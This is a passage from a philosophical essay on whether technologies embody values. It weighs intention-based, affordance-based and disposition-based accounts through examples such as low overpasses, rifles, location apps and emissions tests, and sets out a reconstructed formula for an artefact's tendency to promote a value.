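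The method also changes what the investigator is looking for. If watching people use a dike properly is enough to establish that it embodies safety, the investigator has checked that the dike serves safety but has only presumed that its designers intended it to. That presumption is reasonable for a dike, but historians dispute what the designer of a low overpass intended.

Klenk also asks whose intentions count when designers disagree. One member of a council's design team might want bars on a bench to help elderly people stand up, while another wants them to stop people from sleeping there. Although van de Poel and Kroes do not use the link in the definition to settle such cases, it implies that the intention that counts is the one that explains why the bench has its features. If the bars are too low to lean on but spaced so that nobody can lie down, the second designer's aim explains them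 better. If both aims explain the bars equally well, the bench may embody both a value and a disvalue, which does not seem absurd.

Finally, Klenk imagines a designer who makes a prototype and writes down her intentions, and a manufacturer who then reproduces the prototype exactly but with very different intentions. The two objects have the same shape, material and abilities. On the intentional account they could still differ in value, and someone comparing them would have to decide whose intentions matter.

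Van de Poel accepts this result when the two objects have different use plans, and it is the right result for the microphone that is a baby monitor under one plan and a spying device under another. He could also account for a copyist who has no interest in the value. If a contractor copies a Dutch dike only to earn a fee, the copy still keeps out the sea because the original designers wanted safety, so it can plausibly inherit their purpose.

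The intentional account does worse when two artefacts share a use plan and differ only in their makers' motives. Suppose two towns build identical overpasses on the way to identical beaches, both too low for buses to pass under. One town's engineer wants to exclude black residents, and the other's only wants to save concrete. On the intentional account, the first overpass embodies racism and the second does not, even though families who travel by bus can't reach the beach in either town.

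Van de Poel and Kroes say that a racist history gives an overpass "a certain meaning or symbolic value", and this may be the best way to understand the difference. People may reasonably find it more insulting to be kept out on purpose than because of a budget. But that concerns what the overpass expresses, not how effectively it keeps people from the beach.

Klenk allows that intentions might be one source of embodied value among several, and he does not claim to have refuted the intentional account. His objections are strongest against the claim that a technology cannot embody a value its designer did not intend.

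### Is the account better suited to praise than to blame?

The four test cases include two artefacts designed for something good and none designed for something bad. This is typical, since many engineers deliberately work for safety, health or privacy, but very few set out to make something unsafe or unjust. The Nazi gas chambers, which van de Poel and Kroes discuss, are an exception. They also quote the philosopher Maarten Franssen's proposal that an artefact can be morally bad if its functional requirements explicitly name a bad state of affairs as the goal. Few artefacts would meet that standard.

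Most of the cases that worry critics would not meet a requirement that the designer intended the value. Nobody is known to have designed the organ-donor database to favour patients on the first screen, or the Hewlett-Packard camera to ignore dark-skinned faces. An account that requires designers to intend a value would therefore find plenty of good values in technology and hardly any bad ones, even if artefacts did much more harm than good.

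There is some justification for treating good and bad differently. Praise seems to depend on intention. If a plant is safe only because someone bought cheap pipes, its engineers deserve no credit, and nobody can learn from them how to build the next plant. But people can deserve blame for carelessness as well as malice. An engineer who never considers whether a brake might fail has done something wrong, even without wanting anyone to crash.

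But praise and blame apply to people, and a customer may want to know about the car itself. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, offer a way to describe a technology without first deciding what its designers deserve. In their view, someone who denies that a technology is neutral has to show that its design gives good reasons to expect effects in line with a value. This test doesn't require the designer to have wanted those effects. It can also be applied to disvalues, for example to a case they mention. In the 1980s the Dutch company Philips sold a razor for men that the owner could repair and one for women that the owner could not.

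Suppose the designers meant no harm but assumed that women wouldn't want to repair a razor. The women's razor would not embody unfairness by van de Poel's criterion, though he could say that it fails to embody equal treatment. An investigator using a criterion based on expected effects would open both razors, see that only the men's can be repaired, and ask whether it is unfair that women have to buy a new one when theirs breaks. The designers' good faith would affect how harshly to judge them, but it would not change this effect on women.

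Van de Poel and Kroes claim only that *some* artefacts have embedded values, so they did not need to cover such cases. The dike supports that claim even if intention is only one way an artefact can come to have a value. The problem comes when a regulator or a company uses the same conditions as a complete test, because a company could then pass by showing that it meant well, which almost every company can do.

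## Is it enough that an artefact makes certain actions possible?

A lock pick opens the same doors whether its maker meant it for locksmiths or burglars. Michael Klenk objects to basing embedded values on designers' intentions. In 2020 he proposed basing them on what artefacts enable people to do, using the concept of affordance from psychology.

The psychologist James Gibson coined the noun "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, whether for good or ill. A chair affords sitting because its seat is flat, rigid and about knee-high. Knee height varies from person to person, so a chair for adults may not afford sitting to a toddler. Don Norman, who introduced the concept to designers, adds that most chairs also afford lifting, but not to a child who is too weak. An affordance therefore depends on both the object and the person. In *Explaining multistability* (2021), the philosopher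 de Boer gives the example of a desk, which an adult can read at and a child can hide under.

Gibson wrote in 1966 that he had coined the word "affordances" "as a substitute for values" (quoted in Harrington's white paper on affordances). Klenk instead uses affordances to explain how artefacts can have values. On his definition, an artefact embodies a value if and only if it gives certain people, in certain conditions, an ability that there is reason to welcome or to oppose. If there is reason to oppose the ability, the artefact embodies a disvalue. For example, an AK-47 assault rifle enables people to kill easily. There are moral reasons to oppose this, so Klenk concludes that the rifle is morally bad.

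The definition doesn't mention the designer, so under it two physically identical objects in the same conditions always embed the same values. Engineers can also apply it by using the methods of social science to find out which actions a product makes likely in a given setting, and then asking whether those actions are morally desirable.

### From affordances to values

Klenk's argument that artefacts embody values has five steps:

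1. An artefact embodies its affordances.
2. Every affordance is a response-dependent property.
3. It follows that an artefact embodies some response-dependent properties.
4. Properties of this kind are values.
5. An artefact therefore embodies values.

It is hard to deny that artefacts embody affordances if "embody" just means "have". Klenk uses the word this way, so that "Hans embodies kindness" means that Hans is kind. De Boer rejects a stronger reading, on which designers put affordances into artefacts, because affordances arise in the relation between a person and a thing. Klenk can accept that affordances depend on this relation. A key can open a door only if the right lock exists, but we still say that the key has this ability. However, natural objects have affordances too. A cliff enables one person to push another over the edge, so if enabling an action is sufficient, the cliff also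 has a disvalue. The account therefore isn't specifically about technology, although this doesn't refute it.

Klenk calls a property response-dependent if it depends on both the thing and its context. Suppose, for example, that a tomato is red if it would look red to normal observers in normal light. It is then still red in a dark cellar. Similarly, a chair affords sitting even when nobody is using it. Klenk imagines a 3D-printed AK-47 on an uninhabited planet. Even if nobody ever fires it, the rifle keeps its affordance because someone who went there and tried could fire it. If an affordance existed only while someone was using the artefact, any value based on it would depend on use, as the neutrality thesis implies.

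Another of Klenk's examples fits his definition less well. Europeans stranded in Greenland could not hunt with the local tools because they didn't know the techniques. Klenk says that the tools still afforded hunting but the Europeans were unable to take advantage of it. But if a chair does not afford lifting to a weak child, then the tools afforded hunting to the local hunters and not to the Europeans, who couldn't use them.

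The claim that response-dependent properties are values can't be right as it stands. Whether people can see a shed from the road depends on the shed and its surroundings, but being visible from the road is not a value. Klenk explains this step with the more modest claim that such properties can be *valuable*. He compares affordances to dispositions. A disposition to tell the truth may be valuable for its own sake, even on a day when the person who has it speaks to nobody. Klenk argues that enabling an action can likewise be good or bad for its own sake, regardless of what people go on to do.

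The unused rifle makes it hard to believe that enabling people to kill has final disvalue. Klenk concedes that a rifle in empty space would keep its affordance but plausibly lose its disvalue. This is consistent with his account, because extrinsic final value depends on circumstances. But the obvious explanation for the loss is that nobody is there to kill or be killed. That suggests that enabling people to kill is bad because of the killings it may lead to, which would make the disvalue instrumental. Pitt could accept instrumental disvalue, since both sides already agree that artefacts are useful for good and bad ends. Someone who likes the rest of Klenk's account could follow Brey and not require embedded values to be final.

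An artefact can offer a valuable affordance without embodying a value. Suppose the people living in a house next to a hospital can reach a doctor within two minutes, and there is good reason to welcome this ability. By Klenk's definition, the house seems to embody health, but its walls and roof contribute nothing to the ability. Klenk answers a related objection by saying that an artefact's physical features and its context are both necessary for its value, and that neither has priority. This reply works for the rifle but not for the house. The definition should also require the artefact's own features to explain much of the ability. One way to test this is to imagine a different object in the artefact's place. Someone holding a broomstick instead of the rifle can't shoot, but someone living in a tent where the house stood can still reach the doctor.

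The moral part of the definition needs support too. Wittingslow (2024), in *Building Perfectionist Ethics into Action-theoretic Accounts of Function*, points out that a Tomahawk cruise missile can be a good bomb without being good. Tests can show that the missile hits its target, but not whether anyone should welcome that. Klenk leaves the question of which abilities are good to value theory. There are often reasons both for and against welcoming an ability. A family under attack, for example, has reason to welcome a rifle. Taken literally, the definition then implies that the rifle has both a value and a disvalue, so Klenk's verdict that it is morally bad requires weighing the two.

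### Possible or likelier?

Klenk describes affordances both as making an action more likely and as enabling it, although he warns that these aren't the same. A paved road enables people to cycle but does not necessarily make anyone more likely to cycle. His considered view is that an affordance makes an outcome more likely *provided that* the person is trying to bring it about.

Suppose one company has a betting website that customers must look up for themselves, while another has an app that offers the same bets but also sends its users a tempting message every evening. Someone who has decided to bet can do so equally easily with either, so on the conditional view both afford betting to the same degree. But the evening messages may lead many more people to bet, which is what would worry a critic of the app.

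The conditional view also leaves much of the case for neutrality intact. Tollon quotes Latour's account of the American gun lobby's slogan that people, not guns, kill people. The thinking behind it is that a gun lets a killer do quickly what fists or knives would do more slowly, but never changes the killer's goal. Someone who believes this can agree that a rifle makes a person who is trying to kill more likely to succeed. Whether guns also make people more likely to try is an empirical question, and Klenk's verdict on the AK-47 doesn't depend on the answer. Merely enabling an action would not pass Swoboda and Lauwaert's test, which is based on the effects a design gives reason to expect.

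Unintended harms are a further difficulty for the condition about trying. People don't use asbestos boards to get lung disease, and drivers don't aim to warm the planet. Klenk's more technical definition covers things that happen to people as well as things they do, so he could say that the boards afford falling ill, but then he would have to give up the condition. If he keeps it, his account depends on users' intentions instead of designers', and it misses many of the harms that made designers' intentions seem a poor test.

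### Why isn't a spoon as bad as a rifle?

Klenk raises a problem for his own account using the comic film *The Horribly Slow Murderer with the Extremely Inefficient Weapon* (2008), in which a murder with a spoon takes many years. A spoon makes killing possible, so it seems to share the rifle's disvalue. Similarly, a chair can be used to sit, reach a high shelf, feed a fire or block a door. If every action an artefact makes possible counts, each artefact has a vast number of values, and we learn very little about a rifle by calling it bad.

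Klenk replies that we should describe affordances more specifically. Enabling people to kill easily in any weather is worse than enabling them to kill with great difficulty on sunny days. He suggests three questions for assessing an affordance:

- How many people gain the ability?
- How likely are they to succeed, in normal circumstances, if they try?
- How normal are the circumstances in which this happens?

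These are separate from the moral question of whether there is reason to promote or oppose the ability. The table applies them to the ability to kill.

| Artefact | Who gains the ability? | How likely is success? | How normal are the circumstances? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Hardly anyone | Very unlikely | Absurdly contrived |
| AK-47 | Almost anyone with ammunition | Very likely | Normal wherever people carry such rifles |
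| Kitchen knife | Most adults | Fairly likely | Normal in any home |
| Nuclear missile | A few leaders and their crews | Very likely | Extremely rare |

The questions work well for the spoon. They also imply that a kitchen knife has some disvalue, as well as the value of helping people prepare food. That may seem harsh, but it explains the case for giving knives rounded tips, which Brey's definition does not explain.

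The nuclear missile is a more serious problem. Very few people can launch one, and only in circumstances that almost never arise, so it looks better than the knife on two of the three questions. Klenk needs at least one more question, about how bad the result would be. He could also use a moral theory to select the affordances that matter. A utilitarian, for example, would look for those with the largest effects on welfare. But then people with different moral theories would find different values in the same missile, and they could not use the account to settle their disagreement.

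Klenk admits that nobody is likely to define "normal" or "relevant" without value judgements. People understand these words in light of their practical interests, and he hopes that this is good enough. It often is, as when engineers who test a ladder can agree that people will climb it in wet shoes but not on stilts. Practical interests are less helpful when they conflict. A rifle manufacturer may regard a shooting range as the normal setting for its product, while a surgeon who treats gunshot wounds thinks of the street.

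De Boer suggests looking at the practices in which people use an artefact. A table affords an academic a place to put a laptop and a fencer a place to stage a bout, because each takes part in a practice with its own standards of appropriate action. De Boer also discusses the philosopher Alberto Romele's point that a speed bump slows traffic only where traffic rules and police protect it. Without them, a driver could get out and remove the bump. Researchers who want to know what is normal can then observe what people in the practice treat as correct or incorrect.

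But what is normal in a practice may still be bad. In a gang that trains its members to threaten shopkeepers, threatening people is a normal use of a gun. De Boer wants to explain why an artefact has several stable uses but not unlimited ones, and does not offer a test for telling good practices from bad ones. People also depart from norms that they accept. Students in a study by Jesper Aagaard said they drifted to social media on their laptops during lessons without feeling that they had chosen to, even though they knew it did not help them learn. The laptop drew them towards a use that went against the standards of the classroom.

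### From inviting to demanding

Tollon accepts most of Klenk's account but thinks it needs to explain why people take up some affordances and not others. Drawing on the philosopher Roy Dings, he adds that affordances can be more or less *meaningful* to a person and can have more or less *force*.

A glass of water affords drinking to everyone who can lift it, but only a thirsty person feels drawn to drink. One walker may see a forest path as a way out of the trees, while another sees it as the way home. The path affords walking to both, but it means more to the second because of that walker's history and concerns. Its appeal varies, but what it makes possible stays the same, so Tollon does not conclude that affordances are subjective.

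This helps to explain behaviour, but it is a poor filter for moral purposes. It would remove the spoon's power to kill from the list, because almost nobody has a use for it. It would also remove the rifle's power to kill people for every owner who only wants to hunt deer. The rifle is dangerous because of what it offers the few people who do want to kill people, and Klenk's question about how likely they are to succeed already covers them.

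The idea of force, or how strongly an artefact steers people towards an action, is more useful. Tollon grades affordances from "inviting" to "demanding", and cites research on automatic pension enrolment in the United Kingdom. When employees had to opt out of a pension instead of opting in, participation among eligible private-sector workers rose by 37 percentage points. Employees could join under either system, but the opt-out system steered them more strongly towards joining.

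The sociologist Jenny Davis has developed a finer scale, on which technologies can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. In CaMP Anthropology's *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford* (2021), she says that this vocabulary covers social effects as well as technical functions, and accounts for how effects vary between people and circumstances.

Imagine four versions of a messaging app that can copy its users' address books to the company's computers. The people in those address books have not agreed to this, so their privacy is at stake.

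| How the app handles address books | Force |
|---|---|
| A menu in the settings lets users upload their address book | It allows the upload |
| A message suggests the upload, with equally large "yes" and "no" buttons | It requests the upload |
| The app uploads the address book unless the user finds a switch and turns it off | It pushes strongly towards the upload |
| The app does not open until the user has uploaded the address book | It demands the upload |

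All four versions let anyone who wants to upload an address book do so. If enabling were all that mattered, they would have the same disvalue. Force explains why the last version is much worse for privacy than the first. Researchers can also measure force, for instance by giving the versions to similar groups of users and counting the uploads. The results may depend on who the users are. An experienced user might turn off the switch within seconds, while a beginner might never learn that it exists. Someone whose employer requires the app can't avoid the demand by deleting the app.

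Davis's scale also covers a case that fits Klenk's definition poorly. Klenk asks which abilities an artefact gives people, but the bars on a bench take away the ability to lie down on it. On Davis's scale, the bench allows sitting and refuses lying down.

Force does not determine whether an effect is good or bad. A car that won't start until the driver fastens the seat belt is as demanding as the last version of the app, but it protects people. Once someone has given a moral reason to count an effect as good or bad, force can help determine how much of a value or disvalue the artefact has.

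Tollon applies the idea less convincingly to guns. He says that an AK-47 is more demanding than a handgun because its makers designed it to be as lethal as possible, whereas one might argue that a small handgun is only for self-defence. This appeals to designers' intentions, which he and Klenk wanted to avoid relying on. It also confuses lethality with force. Unlike his pension example, which concerns what people are led to do, the gun example mainly concerns how much damage they can cause. An AK-47 may kill more people once someone starts shooting, but that doesn't mean it makes anyone more likely to start. A handgun in a coat pocket might have more force in a bar fight than a rifle locked in a cellar.

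Klenk later puts more weight on what artefacts invite. In *The Ethics of Generative AI*, Klenk (2025) describes affordances as features that make certain responses natural. He argues that software that generates text, images or speech invites people to experience its output as if a person had produced it, even when they know that no person did. Conversational interfaces, apparent memory and a voice all strengthen this effect. A woman may confide in a chatbot as in an old friend without having tried to experience it that way, so the affordance doesn't fit the earlier condition that the person aims at the outcome. Klenk leaves open whether this affordance is valuable, so finding even a strong affordance is only part of finding an embedded value.

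### Affordances and human flourishing

The philosopher Avigail Ferdman offers a standard for deciding which affordances are good. She holds that people flourish when they exercise certain human capacities well, including those to know, to create, to be moral and sociable, and to use their bodies and willpower. On her view, a technology is good to the extent that it gives people opportunities to develop and exercise these capacities, and bad to the extent that it takes such opportunities away. Her standard gives a reason for welcoming some affordances and not others, which Klenk's definition lacks.

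In *The Goodness of Technology and Digital Affordances*, Ferdman (2024) discusses navigation apps. Someone navigating without one has to notice landmarks and work out how the streets fit together. The app makes the journey easier and less stressful, but its user only has to follow instructions. Ferdman worries that people who rely on such apps may lose the skill of finding their way, and that society may come to value it less.

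Wittingslow welcomes this approach as a way to move from calling something "a good missile" to calling it "good", but asks why Ferdman limits it to digital technology. A lift can replace physical effort just as an app can replace mental effort. Ferdman concedes there is no difference in kind. She maintains that digital technologies still deserve special moral attention because they spread very quickly and, as companies now design them, narrow people's opportunities more than other technologies do. She presents this as a sketch of an argument, and the comparison with other technologies would need evidence. Cars, for example, have also spread widely and greatly reduced how much people walk.

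Her standard also needs to include people other than the user. Target shooting with a rifle takes skill, concentration and bodily control, so it exercises several of the capacities on Ferdman's list. But the case against the rifle depends mostly on the people it might kill, who would lose all of their capacities.

The navigation app also shows why it isn't enough to ask what an artefact makes possible. People who install it can still read a map or ask a stranger for directions, and they can also cross an unfamiliar city without getting lost. If we only count the abilities the app gives people on the day they install it, it looks entirely good. Ferdman worries about what they will stop doing over the following years. To find out whether she is right, researchers would have to compare people who use the app with similar people who don't.

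## How can a tendency be told apart from what happens in use?

A navigation app might tend to weaken people's sense of direction even if none of its users has got lost yet. To make sense of this claim, we need to distinguish what an artefact tends to cause from what it has caused so far. Philosophers who study *dispositions*, or tendencies in the widest sense, usually start with a simpler example. A wine glass can be fragile for fifty years without breaking. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) notes, nothing an object actually does seems necessary for it to have its dispositions.

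### Masks and finks

On the simplest account, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if someone struck it. More generally, an object is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way if it met the stimulus. This covers a glass that stays in the cupboard, because the condition can be true even if nobody ever strikes the glass.

But suppose the owner wraps the glass in thick packing material. If somebody strikes the parcel, the glass won't break, so on the simple account it isn't fragile. Yet the owner wrapped it because it is fragile. Philosophers call the packing a *mask*. It stops the blow from breaking the glass without changing the glass itself.

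A *fink* removes a disposition just when someone tests it. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) imagines a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass. He does nothing to it, but if anyone strikes it, he will cast a spell that makes it sturdy before it can break. Lewis points out that a fast circuit breaker does much the same without magic. A live wire could electrocute someone, but the breaker cuts the current soon after a person touches the wire.

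The simple account also fails in the opposite direction. In another of Lewis's examples, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when someone strikes it. A person nearby hates styrofoam and will tear the dish apart on hearing the sound. The dish would therefore break if someone struck it, but it isn't fragile.

Lewis defends his verdict on the sorcerer's glass by comparing it with another glass from the same production line. The two are exactly alike, and he assumes that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. The other glass is plainly fragile, so the sorcerer's glass is too. He then revises the simple account so that, roughly, a glass is fragile if it has some property of its own, such as weak bonds between its molecules, that would join with a blow to break it *if the glass kept this property long enough*. The sorcerer's glass meets this condition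 because it would break if the spell came too late.

The repair doesn't work for the packed glass, which keeps its weak bonds but still survives the blow. The philosophers Choi and Gundersen keep the simple account and describe the disposition differently. In their view, the packed glass is disposed to break when someone strikes it without its packing, but not whenever someone strikes it. Lewis suggests something similar for masks. People who disagree about whether the packed glass is fragile may therefore agree about everything that would happen to it with or without the packing.

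### Does a filter hide the tendency to pollute or remove it?

Brey's petrol car with a greenbox, a device that captures its exhaust gases, raises the same question as the packed glass. The engine still burns petrol and produces the same gases, so the greenbox seems to mask the car's tendency to pollute. If the owner unscrews it, the car pollutes again. Replacing the petrol engine with an electric motor would remove the tendency.

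The answer is less obvious if the manufacturer builds in the greenbox so that the engine cannot run without it. Philosophers disagree about a similar case, a glass whose own structure would make it sturdy at the moment it was struck. Choi argues that such a glass isn't fragile, and several critics reject his view. For artefacts, it helps to distinguish the whole product from its parts. Some table saws have a sensor that stops the blade as soon as it touches skin. The blade is dangerous on its own, but the saw as a whole is unlikely to cut off anyone's finger while the sensor works. Similarly, the engine tends to pollute, but the car with the built-in greenbox does not. If one greenbox in five breaks down within a year without stopping the engine, the car still has some tendency to pollute, though a weaker one than an ordinary car has.

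Finks are a particular problem for inspectors. Until American regulators exposed the practice in 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the same cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. Their tendency to pollute disappeared whenever an inspector ran the usual test for it. Testers can catch such a car by measuring its exhaust during ordinary driving.

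Lewis's assumption about duplicates may not hold for every disposition. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker observed that a key can lose its disposition to open his front door without itself changing, if someone replaces the lock. Jennifer McKitrick argues that many dispositions, including vulnerability and visibility, depend on an object's surroundings. The tendencies that critics attribute to artefacts, such as the low overpass's tendency to keep bus passengers from a beach, often depend on surroundings too. Investigators who test one artefact to learn about another therefore have to match the surroundings as well as the object.

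### Two opposite mistakes

A single bad outcome, such as the crash of van de Poel's self-driving car, is not enough to establish a tendency. Suppose that such cars have a one in ten million chance of a fatal crash on any journey. A fleet that makes fifty million journeys a year would then have about five fatal crashes a year on average, even if human drivers would have caused many more. One crash therefore does not show whether the cars are safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

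A single crash can still be good evidence that a car has a dangerous tendency if it reveals how the harm came about. Investigators might find that the software mistook a white lorry for the sky and would do so again in similar light. Their evidence for the tendency would be that fault, which they could also have found in a simulator without a real crash.

The opposite mistake is to deny a tendency because no harm has occurred yet. In the earlier example of a car whose brakes fail on one journey in a thousand, about six in ten drivers would complete 500 journeys without a failure, assuming failures are independent (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61). Many of these drivers would probably call the brakes sound.

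A mask can also produce a good record. A factory press with no guard may injure nobody for twenty years because a careful supervisor keeps tired workers away from it. If the owners take the record as proof that the press is safe, workers may be injured after the supervisor retires.

Engineers can study a tendency before anyone is injured. Carmakers deliberately crash a few cars to learn about thousands of others that will never be in an accident. They rely on something like Lewis's assumption, that cars with the same design and materials will respond alike to the same impact. Researchers can also study the mechanism directly, or look at what happened with similar products. They can therefore investigate a tendency that has never appeared in use, but a critic who alleges one still has to produce evidence of this kind.

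### Tendencies that come in degrees

A wine glass is more fragile than a jam jar, but the simple account doesn't allow for degrees of fragility, because it is either true or false that an object would break if someone struck it. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, list such comparisons as one of five problems for conditional accounts, besides masks and finks.

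They call another of the five an Achilles' heel. *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* (Vetter, 2011) discusses their example of a very sturdy concrete block with one weak spot. If the block falls on a particular corner at just the right angle and with just the right force, a chain reaction breaks it, yet nobody would call it fragile. Conversely, a crystal glass may be fragile even if one exact way of dropping it would leave it whole.

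Manley and Wasserman therefore propose that an object is disposed to break when dropped if and only if it would break in a *suitable proportion* of the specific cases in which someone could drop it. These cases differ in height, surface, angle and anything else that affects the result. The glass breaks in many of them and the block in very few. Packing and sorcerers protect the glass in only some cases, so they don't prevent it from being fragile. One object is more fragile than another if it would break in a larger proportion of cases.

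The proportion does not have to be more than half. Manley and Wasserman describe a man who would become violent on about a third of evenings, and it seems right to say that he is disposed to become violent in the evening. Similarly, brakes that fail once in a thousand journeys can have a harmful tendency, even though Brey requires a built-in consequence to occur normally.

Chance complicates the proposal. Vetter imagines an object with a 99 per cent chance of breaking each time someone drops it. It is surely fragile, but there may be no type of fall in which it would definitely break. Manley and Wasserman accept that a case in which an object would very probably break should count more towards its fragility than one in which breaking is only moderately probable. Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, likewise considers things that might not display a disposition even when something triggers it.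 *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (2021) uses causal probabilities instead, on the ground that no conditional account deals satisfactorily with every counterexample.

Vetter also asks what the proportion is supposed to be suitable *for*. In her example, a typical fragile object breaks in at least 70 per cent of the cases where someone drops it. But it may break in less than 1 per cent of all the situations it could be in, because in most of them it is safely in a cupboard. A percentage is therefore uninformative unless we know which cases it covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that it is very hard to say how much each case should count, and that there are infinitely many cases to compare.

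### A formula and an example

We can combine Brey's idea of a tendency to promote or harm a value with Manley and Wasserman's idea of degrees. The following formula is a reconstruction, which none of these philosophers gives:

T = Σ w(c) × [P(V | A, c) − P(V | B, c)]

Here A is the artefact, B is a stated alternative, and V is an outcome that realises the value in question. For each context c, we take the probability of V if people have A, subtract the probability of V if they have B, and multiply the difference by the context's weight, w(c). The weights sum to 1, and T is the total across all contexts. If T is positive, the artefact tends on balance to promote the value compared with the alternative, and if T is negative, it tends to harm it.

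The probabilities have to reflect what the artefact causes. For example, frightened people may be especially likely to install a safety app, so its users might suffer more assaults than other people even if the app protects them.

Suppose an app continuously shares its user's location with chosen contacts, and the value in question is personal safety. The numbers here are invented to illustrate the calculation. Compared with having no such app, it raises the chance of a safe outcome by 0.10 when the contacts are friends who can send help if something goes wrong. It lowers that chance by 0.50 for someone whose controlling partner demands access and uses it to follow her.

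| Context | Change in the chance of a safe outcome | Result with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | Result with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among friends | +0.10 | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| Under a controlling partner | −0.50 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| **Total** | | **+0.04** | **−0.02** |

The app promotes safety with the first pair of weights and harms it with the second, although its effects within each context don't change. The total changes sign when the controlling partner's weight passes one sixth.

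The choice of alternative can also reverse the verdict. A rival app might send a location only when its user presses a button. Suppose that, compared with having no app, it raises the chance of a safe outcome by 0.07 among friends and lowers it by 0.03 under a controlling partner. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it scores +0.06. The first app scores +0.04 against having no app, so against the rival it scores 0.04 − 0.06, or −0.02. A company comparing the first app with no app could therefore truthfully say that it makes people safer, while a critic comparing it with the rival could truthfully say that it makes them less safe.

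Facts alone do not settle which weights to use. A survey might find that one user in ten has a controlling partner, but someone must still decide whether to weight contexts by number of users, by hours of use, or by the number of people who will probably use the app in five years. Someone might also hold that people in danger should count for more than people who merely find the app reassuring. Even adding up the results relies on the moral assumption that small gains for many people can make up for a grave loss to a few. A person who rejects that assumption can look at each context separately and ignore the total.

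The facts also don't determine which alternative to use for comparison. A regulator thinking of banning the app will compare it with what people would do without it, such as telephoning one another. A designer who could easily add a button will compare it with a version with the button. Both comparisons are legitimate because the regulator and the designer are making different decisions.

It also matters how finely we divide the contexts. A broad context such as "among friends" might conceal a small group whose supposed friends are stalking them. Using a few broad contexts avoids counting infinitely many cases, but someone has to decide where one context ends and another begins.

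The formula nevertheless separates the app's tendency from the weights, which indicate how far that tendency affects a chosen population. A record of harm combines the two. The drop of 0.50 under a controlling partner describes what the app would do in that context, whether or not any current user has such a partner. If none does, a weight based on current users is zero and the total looks excellent, but the app still has the tendency, just as the glass in the cupboard is still fragile. What happens to a particular user, her share of the app's realised value, also depends on chance, and she may stay safe despite the app or come to harm despite its help.

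### How cheaper options change what people do

An artefact can make a bad outcome more likely without forcing anyone to do anything. Morrow (2013) explains this in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things* with a simple model from economics. An invention makes some goal easier to reach, for example by reducing the money, time, effort or emotional strain it takes. People are more likely to choose an option when it becomes easier compared with their other options.

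Morrow's example is Iris, who loves musicals and lives three hours from New York. If a Broadway show is worth 10 points to her, a local show is worth 5, and each hour of travel subtracts 1, then Broadway comes to 10 − 6 = 4 and she goes to the local show. A new train cuts the journey to one hour each way, which raises Broadway to 10 − 2 = 8. She now chooses Broadway, although the train hasn't compelled her to go or altered her taste in theatre.

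The location app works in the same way. A man who wanted to know where his partner was once had to follow her, but now he can look at his phone. A defender of neutrality can still blame the man, who already wanted to control her. Morrow takes this defence seriously and gives the neutrality thesis a demanding form. On his version, an invention can have bad consequences on balance only if people have "vicious" preferences or decent users act out of ignorance. A preference is vicious if we may condemn someone merely for having it. Likewise, an invention can have good consequences on balance only if people have decent preferences or vicious users act out of ignorance.

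The argument for the thesis is that an invention affects the world only when people use it or react to its possible use. When a user brings about something bad, the fault lies in what the user wanted or, if the user didn't know what would happen, in that ignorance. Morrow allows that even the Nazi gas chambers might be neutral in this sense, because nobody would have built them without vicious preferences. To refute the thesis, he needs an invention that does harm on balance even though its users are decent and know what they are doing.

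He finds one in industrial fishing. It is difficult to empty a large fishery with traditional methods. Modern equipment makes it easy, so the fish survive only if each crew catches less than it could. Once too many crews exceed their share, a crew that holds back gives up income without saving the fish, because the others will take them anyway. Each crew then has a reason to keep fishing, even if it wishes the others no harm, and all of them end up worse off than if everyone had held back.

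Morrow's other kind of case concerns impatience. Learning an instrument is often frustrating at first and rewarding years later, whereas television is entertaining straight away. Most people give too much weight to immediate rewards, so a television in the living room can lead them to abandon pursuits that would have made their lives better. The two problems can reinforce each other, because a community group becomes less rewarding for everyone when its members stay home to watch television.

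A defender of the thesis could reply that the crews' selfishness and the viewers' laziness are vices. Morrow answers that morality doesn't require constant sacrifice, especially when one person's sacrifice would achieve almost nothing, and that ordinary impatience is a weakness, not a moral failing. He adds that such traits are nearly universal. He argues that excusing technology because saints would use it well is like blaming an insecticide's harm on people's susceptibility to poison.

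John Danaher, in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, is only partly convinced. He thinks that someone who knowingly contributes to overfishing deserves some blame. That seems right, but it doesn't restore the thesis, because the same crews, equally selfish, could not easily have emptied the fishery with traditional methods. Their character therefore doesn't fully explain the change. Danaher also points out that technology can make good results more likely. Cheap monitoring, for example, makes it easier to enforce an agreement to limit the catch.

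Morrow extends the model to people who are tempted to do wrong but have a conscience. Suppose a student would gain 6 points from copying an essay but lose 3 to effort and 4 to guilt. Her net gain would be −1, so she writes her own. If new software reduces the effort to 1, her net gain becomes +1 and she copies. Her temptation and conscience have not changed, and she is still free to refuse. Among many students with slightly different temptations and consciences, the software will lead more to cheat.

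The model can also explain why an artefact's results in use may run against its most obvious tendency. An energy-efficient bulb uses less electricity per hour, but it makes light cheaper, so people may leave it on for longer. If the bulb uses half as much electricity per hour and people keep it on three times as long, they use 50% more than before. Predicting the overall effect requires information about behaviour as well as the bulb. Morrow suspects that designers can more often predict which of several designs will do best. In his example, well-funded interest groups will consult a website about political candidates even if it is hard to use, but the average voter won't, so an easier version would probably shift some power towards voters.

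### Can a defender of neutrality accept all this?

*All Technology is Value-neutral* rejects embedded values completely and maintains that only persons hold values. This is true if holding a value means caring about it, since a location app doesn't care about anyone's safety. But the paper also grants that technologies advance or undermine human values, and this is very close to Brey's claim, which was only that an artefact can tend to promote or harm a value.

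Pitt could also accept every number in the app example without giving up his view. Research on dispositions does not refute him, because it can show that a tendency is real before anyone has come to harm, but not that the tendency is bad. Van de Poel and Kroes, who look for value that an artefact has for its own sake, would need a further argument, because the formula measures only what the app does for people's safety.

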